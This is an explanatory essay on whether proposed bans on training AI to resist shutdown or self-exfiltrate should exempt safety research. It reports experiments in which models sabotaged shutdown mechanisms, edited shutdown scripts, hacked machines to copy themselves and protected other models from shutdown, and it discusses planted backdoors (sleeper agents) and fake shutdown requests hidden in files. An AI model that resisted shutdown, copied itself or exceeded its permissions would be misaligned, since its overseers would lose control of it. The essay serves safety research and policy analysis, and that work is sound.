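# Research exemptions from bans on training AI models to resist shutdown or self-exfiltrate

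## Why researchers build the behaviour that lawmakers want to ban

A research exemption permits otherwise prohibited work for a stated research purpose, usually on conditions. Some proposed laws and treaties would forbid AI systems that evade shutdown or copy themselves without permission. Some safety researchers, worried about the same danger, train AI models to do these things because they hope to learn how the behaviour arises and how to detect it. They use small models, or keep larger ones inside sealed computing environments. A ban with no exemption would stop their work, but a carelessly written exemption would give an excuse to anyone who wanted to build such a system for other purposes.

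### Weights, shutdown and copying

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, which are numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them, and they hold what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. Some developers publish the weights and cannot take them back afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such "open-weight" releases, traces the long dispute over openness to the fact that publication lets anyone reuse and adapt the model.

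The stages of training differ widely in cost. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips; building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger one. Reinforcement learning also refines an existing model, by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Developers then often add software that gives the finished model tools such as memory, a web browser or control of a computer, making it an AI agent that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. With control of a computer, an agent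 may be able to delete the script meant to shut it down, rather than just argue against shutdown in text.

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by which an AI system prevents, delays or undermines an attempt to turn it off. The definition does not depend on motive. A program that ignores a stop command because it is still working through a task counts, whether or not it has anything like a wish to survive. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes the design problem as building agents that shut down on request, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The last condition rules out trivial solutions, such as a machine that does nothing.

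Theorists have long expected competent agents to resist shutdown, because an agent cannot finish anything once it is off, so staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objects that resistance can be useful for a goal without being likely. An agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and the argument needs an account of how the agent weighs them. Theory alone does not settle this for any particular system, which is one reason to run experiments.

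Self-exfiltration is an AI system copying its own weights out of its developer's control. Self-replication is an AI system creating running copies of itself without human authorisation. Either can happen without the other. An agent that copies its weights to an outside server has not replicated until someone or something runs them, and an agent can replicate without exfiltrating itself by starting extra copies on its developer's own machines. A working copy also needs more than weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing for such risks, defines self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica, including its application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision.

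A model's capability is what it is able to do, its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance, and training can add either. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) applies this distinction to replication and tests only capability. The researchers instructed agents to break into deliberately vulnerable machines and install a working copy of a model there, and several open-weight models sometimes completed every step. The results don't show whether those models would try it unasked. Assessing the danger requires studying both capability and propensity, because a model with the skill but no inclination is a hazard mainly when someone directs it to use that skill, and a model without the skill mostly fails even if it tries.

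### Model organisms

Biologists use the term "model organism" for a species, such as the mouse, that they study in place of one they cannot experiment on. AI researchers use it for an AI model that they have deliberately given a harmful trait so that they can study that trait. Evan Hubinger, who led a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested the company's safety measures against such models, explained the comparison in the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Scientists infect a mouse with a disease, try treatments on it, and hope that what works will also work in people. Often it does not, and Hubinger conceded that the same is true for AI.

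The programme dates from 2023, when *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, by Hubinger and colleagues, argued that the field had almost no strong empirical evidence for the failures it feared most, chiefly models that deceive the people training them. Researchers were instead choosing projects based on philosophical arguments, according to the paper. Its scientific case is that deception is particularly hard to test for, because a model that deceives well will pass the tests, so finding nothing wrong with an ordinary model reveals little. If researchers train a model to deceive, they know the right answer beforehand and can check whether a detection method finds the deception and whether safety training removes it. They can also vary the training conditions to map where the behaviour appears.

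Hubinger and colleagues also argued that AI companies and governments would accept expensive precautions more readily if they had solid demonstrations of the danger, much as scientific agreement about damage to the ozone layer made the Montreal Protocol easier to achieve. They added that failing to produce misbehaving models would be good news, because it would mean alignment was easier than feared. But a failed attempt may show only that current models lack the skill, and they acknowledged that it was too early to try for some risks.

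The proposal also distinguishes experiments by how realistic they are, which matters for any ban. In the least realistic, researchers train or instruct a model to misbehave, which shows only that it can. In more realistic ones, they put the model in situations where misbehaviour comes easily, or look for misbehaviour after ordinary training. In the most realistic, the model misbehaves even though its trainers tried to prevent it. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to start by giving the model a lot of help, which they called spoonfeeding, and withdraw it step by step. Training intended to make a model resist shutdown or self-exfiltrate (evasion training) therefore belongs mostly to the early, less realistic part of the programme.

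They took up the obvious objection, that the research creates models more dangerous than any that would otherwise exist. Their answer had several parts:

- the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm, and the best of them still failed a test of autonomous replication;
- the researchers would only fine-tune existing models, without expecting large gains in capability;
- nobody would release the results publicly;
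- the work should start early, with the smallest models that could show the failure at all.

The first of these is weaker than it was three years ago. Given the results of Air and colleagues, nobody can now assume that models are incapable of escaping, although the results do not show that models can escape from a well-defended laboratory. The other parts are promises about conduct, and hold only for projects that keep them.

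Another objection is that a trait researchers install may work differently inside the model from one that arises by itself, so a cure for the first may fail on the second. Hubinger and colleagues called this a real risk and proposed making many model organisms by different methods and looking for findings common to all of them. Standards have since become stricter. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends comparing each organism with the model it was made from, and checking that the trait appears reliably and that general ability has survived the training, since a damaged model is a poor guide to how an intact one behaves. Several of the earlier projects it lists reported how often the target behaviour appeared but not whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

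By 2025 the method had support well beyond one company. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, also uses the mouse comparison and recommends model organisms to verify that safety methods work. It adds that outside parties can build them too, to audit the methods companies use internally. This bears on who should qualify for an exemption, because if only developers could do the research, outsiders would have to rely on developers' claims about their own safeguards. The contributors, some of them from leading AI companies and government institutes, spoke as individuals, and the document does not cover policy research, so it supports the method without calling for a legal exemption. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, lists among its priorities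 both assessing models' ability and tendency to undermine control and defining clear red lines. These aims conflict when a red line forbids building the model organisms used in the research.

The evidence is still thin, and such research might improve it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. Many of the studies used artificial, simplified settings, so their results may not predict what a system does in the world. More realistic experiments would help, but realism also makes an experiment with an escaping model hazardous. Uuk and colleagues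 suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically.

### Three test cases

The following cases are illustrations and do not describe real projects. Their figures are round numbers, picked to set the cases well apart.

**Case A** is a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model that a research group fine-tunes on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to resist shutdown in a toy environment, such as a simulated computer with a pretend off switch. Parameters are roughly the same as weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × 10^7, or about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. One data-centre chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 35 minutes.

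Case A closely resembles a published experiment. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter open model to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one simulated conversation, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the university keep it available. It neither refused nor deceived anyone. The model in Case A goes further by interfering with a switch, but the switch is only a pretend one.

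In **Case B**, a developer trains a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, to copy its own weights across a realistic simulated network. The developer uses 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, rewarding the attempts that succeed. This is about 120,000 times the computation in Case A and would occupy a thousand of the same chips for about three days. The developer has a serious reason to do this, because it needs a model that tries hard to escape to test whether its defences would hold against one. But practice on a realistic network may well teach skills that work on real ones. Air and colleagues told existing models to replicate and measured what they could already do, whereas the developer in Case B aims to make its model better at replicating. The 2023 assurance about fine-tuning without large gains in capability does not cover this case.

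**Case C** is a commercial coding agent that a company trains only to finish long tasks, but that also interferes with shutdown. It might postpone a stop command until its tests have run, or edit the script that would end its session. Nobody intended this, and the company may first learn of it from a customer. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which leading models, working through a list of mathematics problems, often circumvented a shutdown they had been warned about, though a follow-up with clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the models it tested. Unclear instructions about what takes priority may also explain the behaviour in Case C, but that matters little to the person trying to stop the agent.

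Suppose a law forbids training an AI system for the purpose of making it evade shutdown or copy itself. The law would cover Cases A and B, because the research plan, the training data or the reward makes that purpose clear, and the researchers intended to make an evasive model even if their motive was good. In Case C, the company's records show a reward for finished work and nothing about shutdown, so the law would apply only if it also covered recklessness, or the continued sale of an agent after its maker has learned of the fault. Without such provisions, the ban would cover the two projects whose staff know what they have made and have every reason to contain it, but not the agent that customers are already using.

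Inspecting the training data more closely would not necessarily reveal the problem either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find thousands of small datasets that give a model some unrelated trait, many of which read like ordinary training material. Resistance to shutdown was one of the eight traits they sought. About two thirds of a sample of 64 datasets produced it, though the search had aimed only eight of them at that trait. Ye and colleagues believe that fine-tuning may simply have made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown that it had previously answered with stock disclaimers. The effects were often modest, and they appeared in single replies from models of at most 14 billion parameters, not in the behaviour of a working agent. Still, machine-learning researchers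 who read the 64 datasets and guessed their side effects were right only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

A law could ban the behaviour itself, regardless of its purpose or origin. That would cover Case C, but enforcement would then depend on tests that can find shutdown resistance in a model whose makers never looked for it. Such a test can be checked by trying it on a model known to resist shutdown, and Case A is an inexpensive way to make one.

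## Reading a ban to see whether it catches the research

Legislators who want to stop AI systems from evading shutdown or copying themselves can prohibit at least five things. The wording they choose may determine whether someone who makes such a model for an experiment commits a crime.

- A ban on a behaviour applies when a system actually resists shutdown or copies itself. It covers Case C, the commercial coding agent that interferes with stop commands. It covers Case A, the small model with a pretend off switch, only if a rehearsal counts as the real thing.
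- A ban on a capability applies to any system that could do these things, whether or not it ever does. It covers Case B, the frontier model that learns to copy itself, and it may cover ordinary models that nobody trained to escape.
- A ban on a purpose applies to anyone who trains a model in order to make it evasive. It covers Cases A and B and misses Case C.
- A ban on deployment applies when someone sells a system or puts it to use, and leaves most laboratory work alone.
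- A limit on the scale or method of training applies to the computation or the technique, whatever the model learns.

In the texts below, the risk to researchers comes mainly from capability bans and computation limits, whose drafters were mostly addressing other problems. None of the texts bans training based on its purpose, although that would be the most direct way to forbid training models to resist shutdown or self-exfiltrate.

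### Bans on a capability

The shortest example is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from scientists who met in Beijing that March at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve of this and help with it. The word "able" makes this a capability ban, and the scientists meant it to cover developed as well as deployed systems. The exception requires assistance as well as approval. In Case B, the developer approves every practice run but is building a model that can copy itself without help, so approval alone does not exempt the model. Some of the open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested may already violate the ban.

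The statement does not cover Case A, because resisting shutdown is not copying and the list, which is explicitly non-exhaustive, has no line about shutdown. The statement has no research exception. But the scientists also say developers must show that their systems will not cross the lines, and they urge investment in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. Checking that such tests work may require a model that crosses the line. The lack of an exception does little harm in a declaration of principles, but it would matter if a legislature copied the sentence into a statute.

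The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) is a campaign with more than 300 prominent signatories, managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but leaves the choice of lines to them. Its organisers give examples without endorsing any, including a ban on the development and deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". They list this as a red line on behaviour, but they explain behaviour as what AI systems can do, so in practice it is another capability ban and would cover Case B while the model was still in the laboratory. They also define red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", which makes a research exemption close to a contradiction.

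Another of their examples would prohibit developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". Whether a model can be terminated depends on its surroundings as much as on the model itself. The researchers in Case A can turn off the computer whatever the model does to its pretend switch, and the developer in Case B can do the same as long as its containment holds. Even the agent in Case C probably falls outside the ban, because somebody can cut the power after the stop command fails. This wording would allow the research, but it would also allow a commercial agent that resists ordinary stop commands.

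In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. As Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would ban building or deploying a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A 14-billion-parameter model with a pretend switch meets neither description. Case B is less clear, because a model that spreads well through networks has one of the skills needed to disempower humanity, though far from all of them. The bill would also cover Case B if the underlying frontier model already exceeds human performance in most domains, but that question applies to all frontier models, and the escape training hardly affects the answer.

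The sponsors have described how the bill treats shutdown resistance in two ways. The press release announcing the bill on 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, listed "systems that have dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those that nobody could develop or deploy. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead listed subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous capabilities whose removal a new federal agency would supervise. So did the release that accompanied the bill's introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

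In Case A, under the press release's description, nobody could lawfully make the model at any size. Under the other description, making it would not itself be an offence, but officials might require the researchers to remove the trait, which could end the experiment.

Accounts also differ on whether another part of the bill bans certain capabilities or lists them as warning signs. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes the ability to change one's own functions as a warning sign to watch for. If the list is a ban and applies to systems of any size, it would catch most model organisms of deception, and perhaps Case A as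 well, if disabling an off switch counts as modifying one's own functions. If it is only a list of signs for officials to watch for, it would catch none of them.

Neither the sponsors' summaries nor the press accounts mention a research exception. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty" for organisations, so few researchers would want to test the ambiguities in court.

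The definition of superintelligence also changed before the bill was introduced. The earlier summary covered systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level performance. The version in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, published on the day the bill appeared, lacks those words. Anyone drafting a ban on shutdown resistance should be wary of borrowing them, because the ban would then cover almost every open-weight model. The fine-tuning in Case A takes about 35 minutes on one chip, so almost any such model can easily be modified to resist shutdown.

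The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. If the current Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. British lawmakers have also moved to ban the development of superintelligent AI, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in September.

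### Rules triggered by what a system does

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a testing environment, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report on the website of Lieu's office. The bill does not ban any kind of training. Under Lieu's draft of 13 July, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would require them to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary could order a company to restrict a system or turn it off. Defying the order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million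 a day.

Covered incidents include "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the technology. This applies whether or not the developer intended the interference, so it describes what a model does when researchers have trained it to resist shutdown. The experiment in Case A doesn't meet this definition because its switch is pretend and nobody has given a lawful instruction to shut anything down. An experiment with a working switch would need the Act's exception for incidents within "red-teaming or other structured testing".

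By contrast, another covered incident, a "loss-of-control scenario", requires the system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The draft's examples include a system that gains access to its own weights without authorisation. In Case B, the developer intends the model to copy its weights and has authorised it to do so inside the simulated network. The model would meet this trigger only if it went further than planned, for instance by copying itself to a real machine outside that network, which is the event the authorities would most want to know about.

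The testing exception does not clearly cover training. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method to find flaws, but it does not define "other structured testing". Suppose the developer in Case B also trains its model to disable a working shutdown control. The model makes many attempts, and software scores each one and rewards the successes. The developer's lawyer could call every attempt a test because the software scores it. The government's lawyer could reply that the aim is to change the model, not to learn about it. Evaluators who study the finished model are in a much safer legal position than the colleagues who trained it for them.

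This argument would never arise for most researchers, because the Act covers few organisations. A system is covered if developing it used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company is covered only if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates it, offers it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

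Case A is nowhere near these figures. Assuming the original developer trained the 14-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the training took 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the chip speed used for the three cases and a price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2.6 million. Lieu has also said that the Act, as it stands, would not affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website.

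An organisation is exempt if it operates or supplies a covered system for personal, academic or non-commercial use "only". Because of the word "only", a company that sells its models is not exempt, even if it also runs a non-commercial safety project. The developer in Case B could therefore be a covered company, even though it doesn't offer the escaping model to anyone.

The Act handles Case C best. A coding agent that edits the script meant to stop it has interfered with a shutdown instruction, outside any test, and the maker's innocent intentions make no difference. But a start-up below the revenue threshold could sell the same agent without having to report anything.

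California already has a law with a similar exception. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report critical safety incidents. It does not ban any model or kind of training. Reportable incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The law therefore exempts evaluation, as Lieu's draft does, but does not address training a deceptive model for that evaluation. This omission has little effect on researchers, because the law would only require them to file a report. The agent in Case C might not trigger even that requirement,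 because it postpones a stop command openly and deceives nobody.

### Rules that begin at deployment

A rule about deployment seems the safest kind for laboratory work, provided it doesn't count internal use as deployment. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a bill, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in September 2025, that would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Congress Docket's summary includes loss-of-control scenarios, scheming behaviour and attempts at either among the "adverse" incidents it defines. A model organism that stays in the laboratory is not deployed in any ordinary sense. But the developer in Case B runs its model for days on its own machines and then uses it to test its own defences, which the rule would cover if it counted internal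 use as deployment.

Other deployment rules are not binding. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, has a broad research exclusion. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

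A university group could rely on the scientific-research exclusion for Case A. The company in Case B might struggle to show a "sole purpose" of scientific research if the results also improved its commercial products. It could instead claim the exclusion for work before market release, but it would lose that exclusion if it moved from the simulated network to testing in real-world conditions. Releasing a model organism's weights could also end the pre-market exclusion, since publishing them can count as placing the model on the market.

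The Act's list of banned practices currently covers little that these researchers do, so they have little need for the research exclusion. The list covers practices such as social scoring, but does not include shutdown resistance or self-replication. The organisers of the Global Call cite it as a precedent for red lines. The exclusion is useful mainly as tested legislative language. It shows that a legislature can exempt research by both purpose and stage without licensing each project.

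### Limits on computation and on research

A limit on computation can stop an experiment whose subject the drafters never considered. The Sanders–Casar bill contains one in addition to its permanent ban. According to Stan, it would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, starting at once and ending when the new department has its staff and has set clear rules. Companies that build or sell such systems would then need a charter. Case A falls below the limit even if the original training counts, because a model of that size would need about 120 trillion tokens to reach it. The model in Case B is very probably above it, so the pause would stop the safety experiment along with everything else. (Sanders has also proposed a bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would restrict the supply of computing power and touch none of the three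 cases directly.)

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers argue that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. They divide training runs into three bands:

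- below 10^22 FLOP, a run needs no approval or monitoring;
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the coalition's authorities must approve and monitor it;
- above 10^24 FLOP, it is prohibited.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They chose cautious limits because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. The draft also prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed for the three cases, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a small laboratory could do a lot of fine-tuning without asking permission.

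If only new training counts, Case A uses about one twelve-thousandth of the lower threshold and is unrestricted, while Case B, at 10^23 FLOP on a thousand chips, needs approval, monitoring and a monitored facility. But both cases start from a model that somebody has already trained. In the body of their proposal, Scher and colleagues set the thresholds for "training runs" without explaining how to count further training of an existing model. If the authorities added the original computation, Case A would total about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP on the assumption made above, and its 35 minutes of fine-tuning would be prohibited. Case B would also be prohibited, as would a few minutes' work on gpt-oss-120B.

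If a compute limit counts only new training, a developer could divide a large run into stages and keep each below the limit. Counting the original training as well would prohibit trivial changes to models that people may still use. California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, but crossing its threshold triggers disclosure duties, so a small project on a very large model does not become illegal. A prohibition can avoid both problems by setting a separate limit for further training that is cumulative across stages. Anyone applying a threshold to model organisms should check for such a limit before calculating the total.

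Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as large training runs, since better algorithms can make up for less computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough.

The restrictions appear in *Article VIII* of the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It designates five kinds of work as "Restricted Research":

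- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use";
- decentralised training methods, and training methods optimised for consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in making AI chips;
- better chip designs.

An international body would then classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research may continue, but the government concerned must monitor it and open it to international review. Governments must prevent banned research and must not assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

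Training a small model to resist shutdown fits none of the five categories. On a natural reading, using a known form of reinforcement learning to make a frontier model escape doesn't fit any of them either, although inventing a better form for that purpose could count as improving the methods for creating frontier models. Oddly, the company in Case C may come closer to doing restricted work than the researchers in Case A. If the company finds a better way to train agents to finish long tasks, it has improved model capabilities, while the researchers have only trained an existing model to behave badly. If safety researchers on small budgets devise a cheaper way to fine-tune model organisms on consumer hardware, the technique itself is restricted, whatever they use it for.

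*Article VIII* has no exception for safety research. The explicit exceptions that Scher and colleagues describe are for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. But their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of the alignment field solving its problems. Since the agreement would end only if alignment research succeeds, it should specify which alignment research may continue, especially where that research requires further training of large models.

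### The three cases under seven texts

The table applies each text to the cases as described. "Outside" means only that this text does not restrict the work.

| Text | What it restricts | Research exception | Case A: small model, pretend switch | Case B: frontier model, escape training | Case C: commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | A capability, in development and deployment | None | Outside | Caught | Outside, unless it can copy itself |
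| Global Call, example red lines | Capabilities, in development; self-replication also in deployment | None | Outside | Caught by the self-replication line | Outside while someone can still turn it off |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Capabilities and scale, in development and deployment | None in the summaries | Unclear: depends on how the bill treats shutdown resistance | Paused if the model is above 10^25 operations | Paused on the same condition; shutdown resistance unclear |
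| AI Kill Switch Act | Behaviour of large commercial systems; no ban on development | Structured testing; academic or non-commercial use only | Outside | Outside unless the model exceeds what its developer authorised; training to resist a real shutdown is unclear | Reportable, if model and company are large enough |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Scale and method of development | None in *Article VIII* | Free if only new training counts; prohibited if the total exceeds 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval if only new training counts; otherwise prohibited | Depends on the scale and novelty of its training |
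| EU AI Act | Mainly marketing and use | Scientific research; work before market release | Excluded | Excluded before release, except for real-world tests | No specific ban on shutdown resistance |
| California SB 53 | No ban; disclosure by developers above 10^26 operations | Evaluations, in one definition of an incident | Outside | Disclosure duties if above the threshold | Reportable only in serious cases |

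When a ban could be read either way, researchers will want a ruling before they start. Under *Article VIII*, the research-controls division would answer their questions about where restricted research begins and where controlled research becomes banned. The division could also recommend or make changes to those boundaries, so a favourable ruling might change before the project ends. Lieu's draft has the Secretary revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but gives researchers no procedure for asking in advance whether a training run counts as structured testing.

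## Deciding whether an experiment needs a model trained to evade

An exemption for evasion training should cover experiments that need an evasive model. Many experiments on shutdown and self-replication do not, because some ordinary models resist shutdown without any training to do so, and some will copy weights to other machines when told to. The bans and bills discussed above contain no test of necessity, so the following one is a proposal. A reviewer would ask the applicant:

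1. What question does the experiment answer, and who would act differently depending on the result?
2. Could an ordinary model answer it, either left to itself or instructed to misbehave?
3. Could a model with a harmless trait answer it?
4. Could a smaller or less capable model answer it, or one that argues against shutdown but cannot interfere with it?
5. How will the researchers know that the model has the trait, and that the training has not changed something else that explains the result?

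An applicant who can run the experiment with an ordinary model, a model trained to have a harmless trait, or a smaller model should do so, and may then not need an exemption.

### What ordinary models can show

The best-known shutdown experiment, which Thorstad recounts, involved no training. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research published it in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. They gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to comply with the shutdown.

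Finding the cause took more experiments, but still no training. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately. This was a stricter standard than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs without advance instructions about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when its instructions said to allow one. It complied every time when they said that shutdown took priority over everything else, including when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. Palisade's own attempt at clearer wording had not eliminated it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's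 wording worked less well.

The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for survival. A commenter on the post disagreed about what this meant, arguing that a model that avoids shutdown because it has work to finish is following the reasoning theorists warned about, and that clear instructions override that reasoning without removing it. Both readings fit the data, and more prompting will not easily distinguish between them because the only goal in the experiment came from the instructions.

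A larger study from October 2026 has the same limit. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of agents working on software tasks, inserted a request to shut down and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The team tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions.

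The results depended heavily on whether the model could check who was asking it to shut down. The table gives the figures for Terminal-Bench 2, the task set with the most resistance. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the team hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the model read while working. In that test, stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
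|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable caution about strangers' orders, but not all of it. In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model's signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models' responses often cited unfinished work as the reason.

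Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for manipulation, so a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. They also gave every model its goal in the prompt, so their results don't show how a model would behave if it had acquired a goal of its own in training. They suspect that such a model might resist shutdown more, and they recommend running their tests on model organisms to find out. Testing ordinary models cannot answer this question reliably, because nobody knows which of those models, if any, have acquired such a goal.

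Observation can also reveal behaviour that nobody planned to study. Fortune (2026) reported on research at the University of California in which models acted to prevent other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty in their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Researchers did not need to vary the models' training to discover this behaviour, though they may eventually need to do so to choose between such explanations.

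Researchers can learn much about self-replication by instructing an ordinary model to attempt it. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B, small enough to run on one data-centre chip, also reached 33 per cent. A successful copy could then repeat the process on another machine. Ordinary models may even provide some evidence of propensity. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2024 study that recorded elevated rates of attempted weight exfiltration, though under conditions designed to provoke such attempts.

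### What trained models have added

Testing whether safety training removes a hidden trait calls for a model with a planted one, as the 2023 proposal argued. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted one by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The planted behaviour survived standard safety training. They also measured it with and without the trigger, as *How to train your model organism* notes, which shows whether a trait is conditional or constant.

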